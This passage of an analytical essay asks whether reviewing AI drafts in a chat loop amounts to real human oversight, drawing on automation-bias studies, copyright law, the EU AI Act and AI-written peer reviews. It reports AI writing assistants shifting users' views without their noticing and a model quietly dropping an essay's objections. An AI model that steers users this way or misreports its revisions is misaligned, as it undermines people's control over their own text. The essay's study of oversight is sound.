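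Adding up a person's satisfaction at each moment has a similar flaw. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. From the third step on, converting him produces a higher total than leaving him alone.

Always deferring to the earlier self isn't safe either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that still served his original ambition would encourage him to continue even though he was miserable. Deferring to earlier selves would also hold people to views they had good reason to give up.

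A third option is to ask what the person would have come to want without the system. For Carol, that means comparing her views with those she would have reached writing the article alone, much as the experiments compare people with and without an assistant. If she would have settled on a pilot anyway, the model isn't to blame. But by this standard, a model gets no credit for helping someone, as a good teacher does, to reach a better view than they would have reached alone.

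Carroll and colleagues also propose that a system should act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as if the system had done nothing. In the bus example, both Carols would rather have either article than none, so the rule allows both without choosing between them. If each thought the other's article was worse than nothing, the model could write neither. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all and conclude that each can either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful.

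The user's earlier view may also not have been settled. Psychologists call preferences "constructed" when people work out what they want only when asked, so that their answer depends on how they are asked. For example, people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who had never thought about bus fares before opening a chat would have no settled aim for the model to distort. Carol did have one, at least about the demand and the parking charges, but she may have had none about whether to open with a story. If so, a suggestion she liked for the opening would not have overridden anything.

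### Changing your mind while writing

Writers without a model change their minds too. They set goals as they go, find that an argument doesn't work on paper, or accept an editor's point. Writing would be a poor way to think if it could never lead Carol to a new view. Suppose the model had told her that the city can't raise parking charges until a contract ends in two years, and she had confirmed this. She might then sensibly prefer a pilot, and it would be odd to call that a loss of control.

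Some participants in the experiments with biased assistants probably changed their minds because they came across a good point they had missed, and that kind of change isn't suspect. But Jakesch and colleagues' groups moved in opposite directions on the same question, depending on an instruction to the assistant that participants couldn't see. The points may have been sound, but which ones people saw depended on chance, and most people thought the selection was balanced. A human editor can be just as one-sided, though a writer is more likely to know the editor's views.

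Carol's pilot came with hardly any argument, and she never had to weigh it against abolition. There would be more reason to consider her new view her own if she still held it after comparing the best case for each demand, ideally while looking at the note she wrote before the chat. Telling her about the model's habits and asking whether she stands by the article would be a weaker test, because people whom Williams-Ceci and colleagues told about the bias shifted their views just as much as people who weren't told.

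## Whether taking part in the loop counts as oversight

Oversight means that a person actually uses informed, independent judgment and has the power to change the outcome. Carol read all five versions of her article, asked for changes to four of them and approved the last. If the newspaper's editor asks whether a person checked the article, she'll say yes, but she could have done all of this without meeting that definition of oversight.

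### The argument and its premises

People who treat a refinement loop as oversight rarely spell out their reasoning. It would go roughly like this:

1. The user sees each version.
2. She understands what changed.
3. She judges the text independently of the model.
4. She can change it.
5. She does change it when it needs changing.

If all five premises are true, human judgment governs the result, because Carol notices anything she would object to and gets it fixed before she sends the article in. A chat log supports only part of this argument. It proves that the versions appeared on her screen and that she could reply to them, but not that she understood them, judged them for herself and acted on her judgment.

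Small weaknesses also add up. Suppose a draft contains a demand Carol doesn't want. She has a 95% chance of reading the sentence, a 60% chance of registering what it commits her to, a 70% chance of then deciding that it's wrong, and a 90% chance of fixing it once she has decided. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that she removes the demand is

$$0.95 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36,$$

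so it survives almost two times out of three.

A sentence that seemed fine on the first reading will probably seem fine on the next, so her readings are not independent. If they were, five of them would raise her chance to $1 - 0.64^5 \approx 89\%$. If she misses the same things every time, she catches no more in five readings than in one. A large number of turns is therefore weak evidence of careful checking.

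### Seeing a change and understanding it

Carol had every version in front of her, and a 500-word article takes two or three minutes to read. People who give a long report to an agent may see only the finished document, and some will read only its summary. The drafts can matter even though nobody publishes them. A careful reading of the last version would have been enough to find the pilot, but it would have been less help with the parking charges, because that version didn't mention them.

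Even a user who reads everything can miss what a revision did to the argument. One of the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues gave to models supported self-driving cars after listing four objections: the cars would still have accidents, people would need time to learn the technology, other industries would lose money, and the software couldn't handle some decisions. When gpt-5-mini revised the essay, it kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. A student who checked only whether the essay still supported self-driving cars would have missed this change.

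The user can ask the model to list its changes, but the same model writes that list, so she would have to check it against both versions. Comparing the versions side by side is more reliable and would expose a lost correction.

### Judging independently of the model

Carol knows more about buses than most people who might edit her article, which is a good reason to trust her judgment. But expertise doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it against other information.

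In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the people using it missed the event more often than people without an aid. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though reliable instruments contradicted them. Psychologists call these errors of omission and commission, and Carol's article may contain one of each. Nothing in the drafts prompted her to think about parking charges, and she accepted a pilot scheme that conflicted with what she wanted.

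In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. The experiments with biased writing assistants fit this conclusion, since warnings didn't reduce the shift in people's views.

The comparison with a cockpit is imperfect. Unlike a pilot, Carol had no other tasks to attend to and could reread a paragraph as often as she liked. But a pilot can check a recommendation against an instrument that the computer aid can't alter, while Carol could check the article's demand only against her own opinion, which the article may have changed.

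A defender of the argument could point out that Carol put her name to the article, which may well have made her more careful. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But a signature probably makes writers careful about what others might ask them, such as whether a claim is true, and nobody at the newspaper will ask Carol whether the article makes the demand she wanted to make before she opened the chat.

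A user can consult the model and still form an independent judgment, just as a judge can after listening to lawyers all day. But the judge hears both sides, while Carol saw five versions of the case for a pilot and none of the case for abolition.

### Having the power to change the text, and using it

The claim that Carol could change the article is the best supported of the five. If a request failed, she could edit the text by hand or throw it away. Employees often have less power, because someone who has to approve forty drafts in a morning can technically edit every one but doesn't have time.

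It is much harder to know whether people use this power when they should. Röttger and colleagues' participants left most of the AI-assisted paragraphs unedited. Those paragraphs may have needed no changes, or the participants may have let errors through. What matters is the share of necessary corrections that a person makes:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{unwanted features that the user corrected}}{\text{all unwanted features in the drafts}}.$$

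Logs contain the user's corrections, but calculating a catch rate also requires knowing how many times the text departed from what the user wanted. Carol asked for four changes and got them all. Assuming she hadn't changed her mind, the text also departed from two decisions she had made before the chat, on the demand and the funding, and she caught neither.

### Who relies on the argument

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that divides conversations into augmentation and automation, is easy to read as evidence for the argument. The *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) assigns each conversation to one of five types of interaction. Task iteration, learning and validation count as augmentation. Automation covers directive conversations, where the user hands over the task, and feedback loops, where the user mainly passes results such as error messages back to the model.

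In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. By the next report, augmentation led again, 52% to 45%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, and the share of directive conversations had fallen from 39% to 32%. These figures don't show that people took back some control, because Anthropic's definitions don't cover whether users understand the changes or reject bad ones. A conversation in which someone accepts six revisions unread could count as augmentation. A translator who asks for one translation and then checks every line outside the chat would probably count as automation, although she oversees the result far more closely.

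Companies also describe work led by AI as supervised. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models and measures who led the work. It would be the same whether the supervisors had rejected a third of Claude's results or none, so it doesn't show how good the supervision was.

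### Authorship, responsibility and control in copyright law

Authorship, oversight and responsibility can belong to different people. A minister answers for a speech that a speechwriter may have written and a lawyer may have checked. Carol is responsible for her article because she submitted it under her name. If it wrongly accuses a councillor of something, she can't blame the chatbot, but her responsibility doesn't mean that she wrote the sentence or checked the accusation.

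US copyright law uses a notion of control similar to the one in this debate, but to decide authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still own copyright in what they contribute, including their own text that remains perceptible in the output and creative changes they make to it. The Office decides such questions case by case.

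In the US Copyright Office's view, repeatedly revising a prompt is like "re-rolling" the dice, because it gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over the process. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the idea that people become authors of an output by accepting it.

Lawyers have criticized this reasoning. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, objects to concluding that prompting can never amount to authorship. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance* points out that the Office treats prompts like instructions to a commissioned artist without fully explaining why very detailed prompts combined with extensive refinement would still give the user too little influence.

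The dice comparison is too strong as a description of a chat about a text, because the model works from the previous version, and Javaji and colleagues' requests for novelty and practicality took ideas in different directions. But copyright protects the expression of ideas, not the ideas themselves, so this evidence doesn't show that the Office reached the wrong legal result. If Carol had got the model to demand abolition, she would have controlled the demand but might not have been the author of the sentence that expressed it.

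A pending case concerns a much longer loop than hers. Jason Allen made the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, an image generator, and won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). He then used Photoshop to alter the image he had chosen and enlarged it with other software. The Office refused to register the picture as a whole because he wouldn't exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated.

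Allen sued in federal court in Colorado, where he has compared using AI to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The government replied in January 2026 with the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argues that supplying ideas and picking a favourite result didn't make Allen the author of the Midjourney image, however much effort he put in. It adds that he could probably have registered the work if he had claimed only his own contributions, and that the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI.

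The court had not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared on 7 July, and the case still seems to be pending. The Supreme Court's refusal in March 2026 to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* doesn't settle this one, because Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the author. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that Thaler's case left open how much human involvement is enough for copyright.

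The ruling will reveal little about oversight, whoever wins. Allen evidently used a veto extensively, looking at a great many images and rejecting nearly all of them. The court has to decide whether that and his other contributions entitle him to register the whole picture.

### What European law asks of a human checker

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses many of the same points as the argument's premises. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training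 and authority.

These rules are mostly about making oversight possible. They don't set a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much if instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. As a rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This guarantees that someone checks the match and that the checkers don't rely on each other, though both could still trust the machine too much.

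Article 14's requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety rules. Even then, a chatbot that helps someone write about bus fares is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Article 50(4) is more relevant to articles like Carol's and has applied since 2 August 2026. Organizations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Whether the rule applies depends on the publication date, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains, so a text generated in July needed a label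 if it was published in August without such a review.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a fairly high standard for the exception. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. Correcting the grammar, running an automated review or approving the text after a cursory look isn't enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

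Suppose Carol's city were in the EU and a passengers' association employed her to write the article. She would have the relevant knowledge, but asking for plainer language and a stronger ending isn't fact-checking. The association would therefore have to label the article unless somebody else reviewed it. If she checked every claim and then asked the model for the stronger ending, she would need to check the article again.

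Writing as a private citizen, she would probably be outside the rule, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission also says that people who only pass on others' AI-generated content don't have this duty. Possibly nobody would have to label the article, depending on what the newspaper did with it.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that Carol controlled the article either. An editor could verify every fact, approve the three-route pilot as a sensible proposal and take full responsibility for publishing the article. Readers would be better protected against false claims, but the article would still leave out what Carol wanted to ask for.

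### When an expert answers for the text

The Commission gives academic peer review, in which researchers assess one another's work, as an example of human review. At ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, the organizers know who wrote each review, and reviewers are responsible for what they submit, even if they used a model. If responsibility and expertise were enough to ensure oversight, we would expect to find it in peer review.

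Pangram, whose AI detector Russell and colleagues ran on newspapers, classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues describe these reviews as generated or heavily edited by models. They found that the reviews gave scores one point higher on average, on a scale that goes up to 10. The reviews also paid less attention to whether papers were clear, relevant and important, and more to whether their results could be reproduced, scaled up and put to practical use.

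The accuracy of the 21% figure depends on how often the detector is wrong. If it catches every AI-generated review but also flags 1% of human reviews, about 4% of the flagged reviews would be written by humans. If it flags 5% of human reviews, that share rises to about 20%, which would matter a great deal to a reviewer accused of using AI. These errors could also distort the comparison of scores, although random errors would normally make the gap look smaller than it is. As with the newspaper columns, the detector also can't distinguish reviews that AI polished from those it wrote entirely.

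The gap in scores doesn't prove that the models raised them. Generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, or the AI-generated reviews may have gone to better papers. An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), accounted for differences between papers by comparing reviews of the same paper. It used a different detector on ICLR 2024 reviews and looked at pairs in which an AI-assisted review and a human one gave different scores. The AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected if AI made no difference. This modest difference could still come from the kind of reviewer who uses AI.

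A conference can't tell from the text of a review how carefully the reviewer checked it. Some reviewers may have read the paper, chosen a score and used the model only for the wording. Others may have pasted in the paper, read the model's favourable summary and picked a score to match. The conference could learn more by asking reviewers to record a score and their main reasons before they use a model. If the scores then rose by the final review, the model would be a likelier cause than the reviewers' generosity.

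This doesn't show that the AI-generated reviews were wrong, since human reviewers often disagree and a paper may deserve the higher score. But a shift in what reviewers pay attention to could affect which research a field rewards, even if every reviewer found the text acceptable.

### When a human check makes things worse

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can then do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, and the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes may get the blame for them.

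Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would then have to submit this justification to democratic review before adopting the system.

Carol's situation differs from a benefits officer's because she chose to use the chatbot, can stop at any time, and will suffer most if the article misstates her views. It would be absurd to demand an official justification for her use of it. The critique applies more strongly when an organization publishes AI-generated text in bulk and answers complaints by saying that a person approves every item. The organization should have to show that its reviewers catch errors, just as a factory has to show that its inspectors find defective parts.

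A weak check is better than none if everything else stays the same, but a publisher that trusts its reviewers may let the model write more, or on riskier subjects, than it would without them. If this doubles the number of errors from 100 to 200 and the reviewers catch 30% of them, 140 errors get through, compared with 100 if there had been no review and no expansion.

### A standard someone could check

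A writing loop would count as oversight if it left three kinds of evidence: a record of the user's aim from before the first draft, a way to see what the model did to each part of that aim, and at least some corrections that mattered and lasted.

The record can be the short note that Carol could have written before opening the chat, such as "no fares on any route from next year, paid for by parking charges, because quarrels over fares delay buses and endanger drivers". The model had no part in writing the note and its drafts can't change it, so she can check the article against it. She may revise the note, but she should write down why. If she crosses out the plan to abolish fares and adds "the parking contract runs for two more years, so a pilot first", anyone can see that she made a decision.

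For changes to be visible, she needs to compare the final text with the note and with any version in which she corrected something.

A correction is consequential if it changes something in the aim and the change survives to the published text. Fixing commas doesn't count. Here is how Carol's original conversation would do, alongside the one in which she asked for abolition at turn two and a later rewrite weakened it:

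| | Recorded aim | Visible changes | Correction that mattered and lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | None | No comparison | None to the demand or funding |
| Correction at turn two | Only in her request | No comparison with version 2 | Made, then lost at turn four |
| Same conversation with a note and a final check | Written before the chat | Final text compared with the note and version 2 | Abolition and parking charges restored |

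A user whose drafts are right from the start will have nothing to correct, and she shouldn't fail the standard for that. An organization can test her by planting errors, much as airports test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A publisher could occasionally change a demand or reverse a reason in a draft, record whether the reviewer notices, and restore the text before publication. Reviewers should know about the tests but not which drafts contain them.

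Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes a reasonable number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Even someone who catches ten out of ten could have a true miss rate as high as 26%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots a call to double the fares may still miss a proposal for a cautious pilot program.

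People could nominally meet the standard by writing a vague aim that almost any draft would satisfy, such as "make the case for better buses", so the note has to be specific enough that a draft could fail to meet it. The standard is unnecessary for a birthday message, and someone writing a private letter can skip the planted errors. For an article on what a council should do, Carol would need perhaps two minutes to write the note and five for the final comparison.
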